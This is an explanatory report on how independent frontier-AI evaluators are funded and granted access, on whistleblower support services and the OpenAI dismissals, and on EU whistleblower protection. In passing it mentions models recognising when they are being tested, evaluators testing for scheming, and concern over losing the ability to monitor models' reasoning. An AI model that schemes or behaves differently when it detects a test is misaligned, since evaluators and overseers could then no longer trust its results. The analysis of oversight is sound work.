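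The clearest sign of METR's dependence is in its own account of the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, Reuters reports. OpenAI was not paying them a fee, so the influence came from access alone.

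An evaluator can avoid this problem only by testing models that it can obtain without permission. METR's website lists 22 assessments up to September 2026. Three were done without a company's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model this way.

Anthropic named Faculty, a London AI firm, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 employees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. A month later, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic listed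 independence among its requirements for outside evaluators, meaning that they should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how an evaluator that Anthropic pays directly could fully meet that requirement.

Accenture's wider partnership with Anthropic may create a stronger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. If Accenture received all of Anthropic's billion, it would earn $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion in revenue it reported for its 2025 financial year. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, although Faculty alone might find that harder. But in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 of Accenture's staff. Accenture earns money by persuading other firms to adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe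 could damage its own sales. NPR found that neither company mentioned this possible conflict in its press release about the evaluation.

Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Some supervision of newcomers is understandable, but a favourable report most needs to be free of the company's approval when the evaluator is inexperienced and has large commercial ties to the company. Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic but leave their joint business in place.

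The UK AI Security Institute does best on ownership and payment because it belongs to the state and sells nothing to the companies. On access, it is no better placed than the others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's work with the British and American institutes as voluntary. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and that companies have no obligation to listen to it.

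A state institute may also face pressure that a private evaluator does not. Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they increasingly use the companies' products. A minister could therefore find a critical report inconvenient, even if the company could not suppress it.

### Can an evaluator be trusted if the company pays it?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

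1. The company chooses the evaluator and can refuse to hire it again.
2. An evaluator that needs the work therefore has a reason to soften or omit unwelcome findings.
3. Readers cannot tell whether it has done so, because they see the report but not the evidence behind it.
4. Nobody should trust a report if its writers had a reason to distort it and readers have no way to check.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own outside evaluators, and no law makes them accept anyone else. Evaluators also have an incentive to soften their findings, which is stronger the more they need the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that payment is not the only problem, because an evaluator must also consider whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives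 bias auditors towards the results managers want.

Readers of many evaluation reports, though not all, cannot tell whether the evaluator was independent. A report that describes its methods, redactions and limits gives readers something to check, and a second evaluator may be able to repeat some of the tests. Both are possible only if the company's terms allow them.

The final premise is too strong. People reasonably believe witnesses who speak against their own interest, and the same applies to an evaluator that reports findings its client did not want. When Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version of Claude Opus 4, any commercial incentive favoured the opposite advice, so payment gives no reason to doubt the warning. The argument therefore justifies caution about favourable or vague findings, but not ignoring everything a paid evaluator publishes.

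The argument also applies to more evaluators than its supporters may intend. All four premises apply to METR if "hire it again" is changed to "let it in again" and "needs the work" to "needs the access". Anyone who rejects all paid evaluators on these grounds should also reject nearly every evaluator of unreleased models, including the state institutes, and would then have to rely on the companies' own claims.

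### Apollo Research's replies

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid properly and should limit the harm payment can do. It wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries. Until a better system exists, it generally asks clients for a fair market price. It refuses work if the fee depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

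A fair price guards against one abuse, a company buying goodwill by paying far more than the work is worth. But the market is so small that it is hard to tell what a fair price is. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the most advanced models come from a handful of companies. A fair price also doesn't remove an evaluator's wish for another contract, because losing a client who pays fairly every few months would hurt it as much as losing one who overpays once.

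The ban on fees that depend on results is necessary but easy to meet. By Koivula and Tlaie's account, Arthur Andersen would have met it, because its consulting fees did not depend on any particular audit opinion, but it still wanted to keep the client. Koivula and Tlaie also warn against relying on regular contracts from one company. Apollo Research is exposed to this risk, since most of the testing rounds it lists were for OpenAI. The number of rounds is only a rough guide to revenue, but losing OpenAI as a client would probably hurt Apollo.

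Apollo Research's rule against grants and investments doesn't mention money that a company pays for Watcher. This gap became more important after the conversion. Apollo Research published these rules two months before it announced the product arm. It could close the gap by refusing to sell to companies it evaluates, or at least by naming those that buy.

Apollo Research's third reply, made in January 2026, was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, that a non-profit would struggle to meet it, and that the remaining safety work was far more than the field could handle. Other evaluators' growth gives this argument mixed support. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC. But METR, a non-profit, announced in August that it had raised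 commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024.

METR's success shows that a non-profit can raise a large sum, at least in a year when AI incidents dominated the news, but not that several evaluators could do so at once. METR also had fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its funding was large relative to its size. Apollo Research could reasonably answer that depending on a few donors is also risky. The argument about scale explains why Apollo wanted investors, but it gives readers no additional reason to trust what Apollo publishes.

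Apollo Research's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. After the conversion, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised tests, and in December it publicly criticised its largest known client. A company that cared only about its next contract would have done neither. However, outsiders know about these cases because Apollo made them public, and they cannot count how often an evaluator kept quiet.

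### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best-known experimental evidence on this question comes from pollution control in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state's regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories, selected at random, and compared them with the rest.

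The researchers assigned auditors to the selected factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests that honest reports changed the factories' behaviour.

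The result supports the premise about incentives because factories were randomly assigned to the different rules. But the researchers changed several things at once. The improvement may be due as much to the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy as to the central pool, so it doesn't prove that moving the money alone would be enough.

AI evaluation also differs in ways that make the remedy harder to copy. A technician can remeasure the same pollutant at a chimney, but nobody can recheck a model's tendency to scheme this way, because two competent teams may disagree about what counts as scheming and the model may recognise both tests. It would therefore be hard to reward AI evaluators for accuracy, except on questions such as whether a model can complete a particular hacking task. Random assignment needs many qualified auditors, and only a few organisations can test for scheming. Most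 AI evaluators also report to companies that have promised only to consider their findings, whereas Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory for its emissions.

Repeat checks would transfer most easily. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, and the first would have more reason to be careful if it expected this. The checks would take more of the company's time and require it to give another outside group access.

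### Disclosure and limits on commercial ties

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, describes how it applies the five main requirements: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. It asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts nothing from others, and discloses the arrangement in every public report. Companies may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not hide a poor result. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

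Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Evaluators also can't always get the terms they want. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 SecureBio was in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider wider rights after SecureBio finished its review. A voluntary standard gives an evaluator a principled reason to refuse such terms, but a company can then turn to a less strict evaluator.

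More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, went further in an open letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatories. They asked that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern embedded evaluators, and that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also wanted protection from retaliation. In October, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

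METR and the British institute appear to meet the letter's conditions on ownership and money. Faculty doesn't, because its parent has a joint business group with Anthropic. Apollo Research meets them as long as no frontier company becomes a significant customer for Watcher. The letter does not rule out an ordinary fee for an evaluation, so it leaves open whether repeat business could compromise an evaluator's independence. Some of the letter's supporters are evaluators who would gain if companies could not hire large consultancies. That interest is no reason to reject the conditions, but it may help explain why they are stricter about other commercial business than about fees.

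### Who else could pay or choose

With pooled payment, companies would contribute to a common fund, and someone else would select and pay the evaluators. Anthropic says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. The idea has a precedent in Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. As an insurer, the association presumably stood to lose money if an inspector passed a faulty boiler, whereas most AI evaluators have no comparable financial reason to be right.

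A funding pool works only if the companies do not control it. If they appointed its managers, an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports could lose work from all of them instead of just one. Government money avoids this problem but exposes evaluators to policy changes and annual budgets. Neither source gives an evaluator the right to enter a company. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination when it dislikes the findings.

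Fathom proposes a middle way in which the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without official oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". The risk of losing its licence for being too lenient partly offsets an evaluator's fear of losing a client. But if companies still choose among the licensed bodies, they can pick the most lenient one, as Gujarat's factories presumably did. The scheme would work better if the government assigned the verifier or regularly rechecked its work.

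American lawmakers have begun to adopt the idea. In July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft and which includes such bodies as a central provision. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for verification bodies and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. The companies' support may suggest that they do not expect the new bodies to be very demanding.

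Assurance levels indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four, from a time-limited audit of a company's systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labelling audits this way would prevent a company from presenting a week of testing as equivalent to a year's inspection. But to reach the highest level, auditors would need lasting access that a company could not withdraw after a bad report, and none of the four evaluators in the table had yet secured it in 2026.

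## What whistleblower support organisations do

Employees may know of dangers that an evaluator never sees. A whistleblower is someone who reports or discloses wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work. Whistleblower support organisations help these people judge what they have seen, protect themselves and decide whom to tell.

### Five ways to raise a concern

Suppose an engineer learns that her company tested whether a model could help build biological weapons, then trained it for several more weeks and released it without repeating the test. She has five options.

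| What she does | Who learns of it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the concern internally | A manager, the legal department or a company hotline | The people responsible may also judge the complaint |
| Reports it to an authority | A regulator or another public body | The authority may be powerless if the company broke no rule |
| Discloses it publicly | Everyone, usually under her own name | She may lose her job and can't take the disclosure back |
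| Leaks it | A journalist or other outsider who keeps her name secret | The company may trace her |
| Asks an outsider for advice | An expert or a lawyer | Advice alone changes nothing at the company |

People can ask for advice without revealing anything secret. An engineer could, for example, ask an expert how soon further training makes a test out of date. But if she attaches the test report, she has made a disclosure, even if she only wanted advice.

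Leaking and whistleblowing overlap. An employee who secretly gives a reporter a product's launch date is leaking but not whistleblowing, because the date reveals no wrongdoing or danger. An employee who secretly passes on evidence of a skipped safety test is doing both. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that companies sometimes dispute the more flattering term, "whistleblower", and describe the source as merely disgruntled.

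A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that they usually raised the matter informally, then tried an official channel, and approached the media only when both had failed. People who leak anonymously may still be identified. In February 2026, insiders told reporters that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, email and documents to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

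### Dangers that break no law

An AI researcher who finds something worrying at work may not know whether it is illegal or which authority deals with it. Whistleblowing is usually understood as reporting broken rules. An accountant who finds false invoices, for example, knows that they are illegal and can look up which authority deals with fraud.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the letter to argue for protection designed for the AI industry. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so he has an interest in the subject, but the legal gap he describes is real. A policy analyst told Transformer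 that public health laws might cover some catastrophic risks, but less clearly the danger of very persuasive AI systems. An American bill that would protect people who report substantial dangers as well as violations was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The insider may also be unsure whether the danger exists. The engineer in the example may not know whether the extra training could have changed the test result, or whether another team repeated the test without telling her. If she raises a false alarm, she may damage her career and her colleagues' reputations. She could resolve much of the doubt by asking a specialist, but her confidentiality agreement may stop her from describing the problem.

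The AI Whistleblower Initiative, then called OAISIS, concluded from a year of research that the lack of a trusted and neutral source of advice was a major obstacle. It reported this in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, which introduced its service to fill that gap, so the finding supported its case for the service.

Speaking up can also be expensive. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth at the time, by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

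### How Third Opinion works

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed its main service for people who are still unsure about a concern. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains how someone who works on frontier AI can question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Lawyers and journalists who need an expert opinion on such a person's concern can also use the service.

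The insider submits a question through a form on the Tor network, which hides users' locations by sending their traffic through several computers. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, an open-source program that newsrooms also use for confidential tips, and AIWI hosts it on its own server in Germany. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it can't notify the insider of a reply. The insider receives a login code and has to check for replies every day or two.

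AIWI then arranges a call with the insider through anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real name given. They refine the question and discuss who could answer it. AIWI asks what type of organisation the insider works for so that it can avoid experts with ties to that organisation. It usually has to recruit experts for each question. The insider can suggest people, and can refuse to let AIWI show the question to anyone whose identity the insider doesn't know.

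Experts see the question only after they accept confidentiality terms. They may let it inform their own research but may not reveal that it came through Third Opinion. Answers can take several weeks. AIWI passes them on, relays any further questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

If the answers settle the worry, the process ends. Otherwise, AIWI helps the insider find a support organisation covered by legal privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communication confidential. The insider can then share the secret details with that organisation. AIWI can also introduce the experts to the lawyers where the law allows, and help find money for the costs. In its experience, most insiders look for support far too late.

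AIWI does not guarantee an expert or a correct answer, and it warns that nobody can promise complete anonymity. Much of the risk comes from the insider's own equipment and habits. AIWI advises people to avoid work computers, connect from a public network they rarely use, and rewrite the question using an AI model that runs on their own machine, to remove their writing style.

### A question that gives nothing away

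AIWI illustrates the process with Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs and has noticed that it doesn't publish its evaluations. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" Someone could infer from this wording that the lab doesn't, which he wants to keep secret. After the call, he instead asks what any developer should consider when deciding whether to publish such results, and what leading companies have publicly done.

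The engineer who knows about the outdated weapons test needs even more care, because her facts are more specific. She might first write: "We tested our model for biological risk in March, trained it for six more weeks and released it in May. Was that safe?" A colleague could recognise the company from the dates alone. She could ask these questions instead:

1. What kinds of further training can make the results of a dangerous-capability test unreliable?
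2. What evidence would justify releasing a model without a new test?
3. What have leading developers said in public about repeating such tests?

None of these mentions a particular model or suggests that anyone skipped a test. An expert might reply that the content of the extra training matters more than its length, and that a short retest with the hardest questions would remove most of the doubt. If the engineer knows that the extra training included a lot of biology and that nobody ran even a short retest, she has good reason to speak to her manager or a lawyer. If the training only changed the model's tone, she may decide there is little to worry about.

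This caution makes the advice less reliable. The expert can't examine the evidence, so the person asking has to apply a general answer to a case that only she can see. She may also leave out the most important detail because she doesn't realise that it matters. An unusual problem is also hard to disguise when only a few companies train frontier models. AIWI asks users to imagine a knowledgeable member of their team reading the question and trying to guess who sent it. Some of the most serious concerns may be impossible to describe usefully without revealing the sender, and people with such concerns should go straight to a lawyer.

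Outsiders do not know how many people have used Third Opinion or what they did afterwards. AIWI has to keep this confidential to protect its users, and deleting the conversations leaves it with little to count later. The service may also do the most good where nobody notices, for example when an expert shows that a worry is unfounded or a user persuades a team to repeat a test. Even if a former user made a famous disclosure, AIWI's contribution would be hard to judge, because the user might otherwise have asked a friend or hired a lawyer. AIWI could publish yearly totals of questions and referrals once the numbers were large, since a total of two or three might help a company find a source.

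### Psst and The Signals Network

Other organisations support people who have moved beyond asking for an opinion. AIWI's online directory lists lawyers who advise whistleblowers for free. The Signals Network, one of its partners, is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers from several industries, including with legal and psychological help. AIWI quotes The Signals Network's advice to find a lawyer as early as possible, whether or not the person intends to stay anonymous.

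Psst, a non-profit that serves technology workers among others, runs an encrypted digital safe. A worker can deposit information there before deciding what to do with it. Psst can look for others with similar concerns, so that the worker does not have to come forward alone.

An engineer who isn't sure whether an outdated test matters could start with Third Opinion. If she is sure but afraid of being the only witness, Psst's safe would suit her better. However, the safe may hold the kind of confidential material that Third Opinion tells people to leave out, so she would need to understand her legal position first. Psst also can't match her until someone else from the same company comes forward, which may be unlikely in a small team. xAI's safety organisation, for example, had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to insiders.

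### The campaign for published policies

AIWI also tries to improve the channels inside companies. On 30 July 2025, it launched a campaign with the support of more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), AIWI demanded that companies first publish their policies, and then information on how well these work in practice. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had not.

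OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that restricted what its staff could say. Transformer found the policy rather general, with little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute. Outsiders could see this conflict of interest only because the policy was public.

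Anthropic was about to publish its own policy in December 2025, according to Transformer. In 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after similar steps by Anthropic, and described the update as one-upping its rival. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. A company that Koch declined to name responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

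Koch's second demand, which is harder to meet, is that companies publish statistics on how often employees use the internal channels and how the company handles their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025. The figures would need careful reading, because a company with no reports in a year may have no problems or may have employees who don't trust the channel. It would help to know how many reports the company investigated, how long the investigations took, and how many of the employees who made reports still worked there a year later.

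It isn't clear how much the campaign changed. OpenAI had published its policy nine months before the launch. Anthropic decided to publish after the launch, but California had meanwhile adopted a frontier AI law that protects whistleblowers, so Anthropic may have had other reasons. AIWI also lobbied companies in private, and outsiders can't tell whether it persuaded any of them.

### Six named cases and sixteen anonymous ones

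In 2026, AIWI published a collection of 22 cases so that insiders could learn what happened to others who spoke up. Six of the cases involve named people.

| Person | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that silenced departing staff | Public scrutiny of the agreements |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm that the company knew about and concealed | Her testimony shaped EU and British laws on online safety |
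| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety | He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remained unemployed |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexualised images from an AI tool | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on AI risks | Google changed how it organised its work on AI ethics |

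AIWI found that all six first tried to raise the matter internally before going outside the company, and that every company changed something. At least three had legal support, and AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher because people don't always mention it.

These cases don't show that speaking up usually works. AIWI picked the 22 cases from more than 70 and relied on public sources, and a complaint that achieved nothing is less likely to make the news. If 100 people raised concerns and a researcher heard only about the ten who brought about a visible change, every case in the researcher's collection would end in a change, although 90% of the attempts had failed. Relying on public sources also leaves out successful internal reports, since a problem that a manager fixes quietly never becomes a public case.

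The effects are uncertain too. AIWI says at one point that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's law, and at another that the direct link is unknown. The second claim is safer, because many people were calling for such protection at the time. The six cases also provide little evidence about frontier AI specifically, because only Kokotajlo worked for a company whose main business was developing frontier models, and his best-known complaint concerned a contract.

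The 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, are more relevant. In all of them, insiders spoke to journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one OpenAI case, employees said the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

AIWI infers that anonymous disclosure is now far outpacing named disclosure. The comparison is weak because some people take years to attach their names to what they revealed, and a few of today's anonymous sources may still do so. OpenAI may appear so often in the collection partly because journalists write more about it than about smaller developers. AIWI did not ask any of the companies to confirm or correct the accounts. The collection is therefore more useful to insiders as a set of experiences than to researchers as a source of statistics.

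### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research in London, and Wang had led a team at the British government's institute. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information had reported that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging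 app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. All three lost their jobs a week later.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full a 9 October statement in which OpenAI says the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in public. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that they violated policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to an executive's email in itself. OpenAI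 denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says it forgives mistakes made in good faith and generally keeps individual cases private.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although this was his job and the company was still working out the rules. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was her access to the executive's email. She says OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when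 she asked, and that when she opened a message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of the leak, as does Greenblatt.

### Is talking to an evaluator a disclosure?

If a company has invited an evaluator and told an employee to answer the evaluator's questions, their conversations are part of the employee's job. The employee makes an unauthorised disclosure only by passing on something the company has decided to withhold. An employee who shares nothing secret can still break a workplace rule by using a channel the company has not approved.

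OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, so his case depends on what he said and where he said it. He disclosed nothing if he only used Signal for things he was allowed to discuss, but passing on protected details of the company's models would be a disclosure, whatever his motives. Balesni's case is less clear because Greenblatt had two roles. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, but the proposal Balesni discussed with him was about preserving people's ability to monitor models' reasoning across the industry. Wang's case, as she describes it, involved no outsider.

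An unauthorised disclosure can still be whistleblowing if it reveals a danger. None of the three researchers uses this defence, because they say they disclosed nothing confidential. They accuse OpenAI of firing them on a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes the real reason was his warnings inside the company about the loss of monitoring. If he is right, OpenAI used his contact with METR as an excuse to retaliate against him for raising a concern internally.

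The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons not to admit it. A company that had found a real breach might also say little, to protect its secrets and its former staff's privacy. The three have reputations to defend and may not know all the evidence against them. An independent investigator might establish more, but the disappearing messages could make that difficult.

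The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but people who don't know why three colleagues were fired may well avoid anything that looks similar. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called clear and good rules a key early test of whether OpenAI meant it.

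NPR reported that OpenAI's November terms for Apollo Research restrict conversations with employees the company has not approved, which answers part of the request. OpenAI employees therefore first need to know whether a conversation is allowed. Anthropic took a more open approach with METR in October, telling employees that they should share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

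Third Opinion could cause similar trouble for its users. Someone who follows AIWI's rules shares no secrets, but an employer may still object to the contact itself. The Tor network, anonymous calls and automatic deletion protect an insider from exposure, but a security team that found traces of them might suspect a leak. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, yet he and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals. AIWI's users normally consult the experts first, and a lawyer only if they are still worried. An employee whose contract or company policy restricts contact with outsiders would be safer seeing the lawyer first.

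## What EU law offers an AI whistleblower

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation at work for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's existing whistleblower law to such reports. How much this helps an insider depends on where they work and whether the danger they have seen breaks a rule.

### From one sentence to national law

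*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection. Before August 2026, it covered someone who reported an AI problem only if the problem also fell within one of those areas.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before the AI Act's whistleblower protection began. The law's full title, given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the three regulations it changed and does not include the Whistleblower Directive. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibited practices. Article 87 appears to have kept its wording and starting date.

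A directive requires governments to write its rules into national law, so an employee who loses her job normally sues under her own country's statute. In a guide for possible whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch report that all member states had passed such statutes by July 2025. The Commission had not yet confirmed that these met the Directive's standards, and in 2024 it had found weaknesses in several countries' rules on retaliation and on which breaches people can report. Member states also still had to add the AI Act to their statutes. If a country is late, an employee can argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of an EU regulation, but relying on that is risky.

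### Who can report, and what they need to believe

The Directive protects employees, former staff, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report, and "facilitators", people who help with the report in a work-related context. Only individuals can be facilitators, as Koivula and Koch point out, so an organisation such as AIWI doesn't qualify.

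The Directive probably also protects an external evaluator's staff, because it covers information about other organisations that people deal with through their work. An evaluator employed in Paris could then report a breach to an authority even if her employer's agreement with the AI company prohibited it.

In the earlier example, an engineer's company released a model without repeating an outdated test for biological risk. This may breach Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. To be protected, the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She then stays protected even if another team turns out to have repeated the test. Her motives don't matter, but she can face penalties for knowingly reporting something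 false.

A breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. For example, a company might commit a breach if it ran a required test but made it so easy that no model could fail.

### Inside the company, to an authority or in public

The engineer can report internally, go straight to an authority, or do both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. They must confirm receipt of a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person to follow up, and tell her within three months what they have done or plan to do. A smaller AI company may have no internal channel, but its employees can still go to an authority. Authorities must meet the same deadlines, except that they can take six months to respond in justified cases.

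People who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority. This includes people who report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office opened its own channel.

Going public is riskier. The Directive protects the engineer only if at least one of these conditions holds:

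- She reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to help, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

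A whistleblower who goes straight to a journalist after her manager ignores her has not met the first condition. The reference to irreversible damage could help AI insiders, since a company cannot take back a model once others have copied it. They would find it harder to rely on for a danger that might appear only in several years.

### Secrecy, contracts and the burden of proof

The staff who handle a report may not reveal the engineer's identity, or details that point to her, without her explicit consent unless an investigation or court case requires it. In that case, the authority must warn her first, except where the warning would endanger the proceedings. If she reports anonymously and the company later identifies her, she is still entitled to protection. Each country decides whether its authorities have to follow up anonymous reports.

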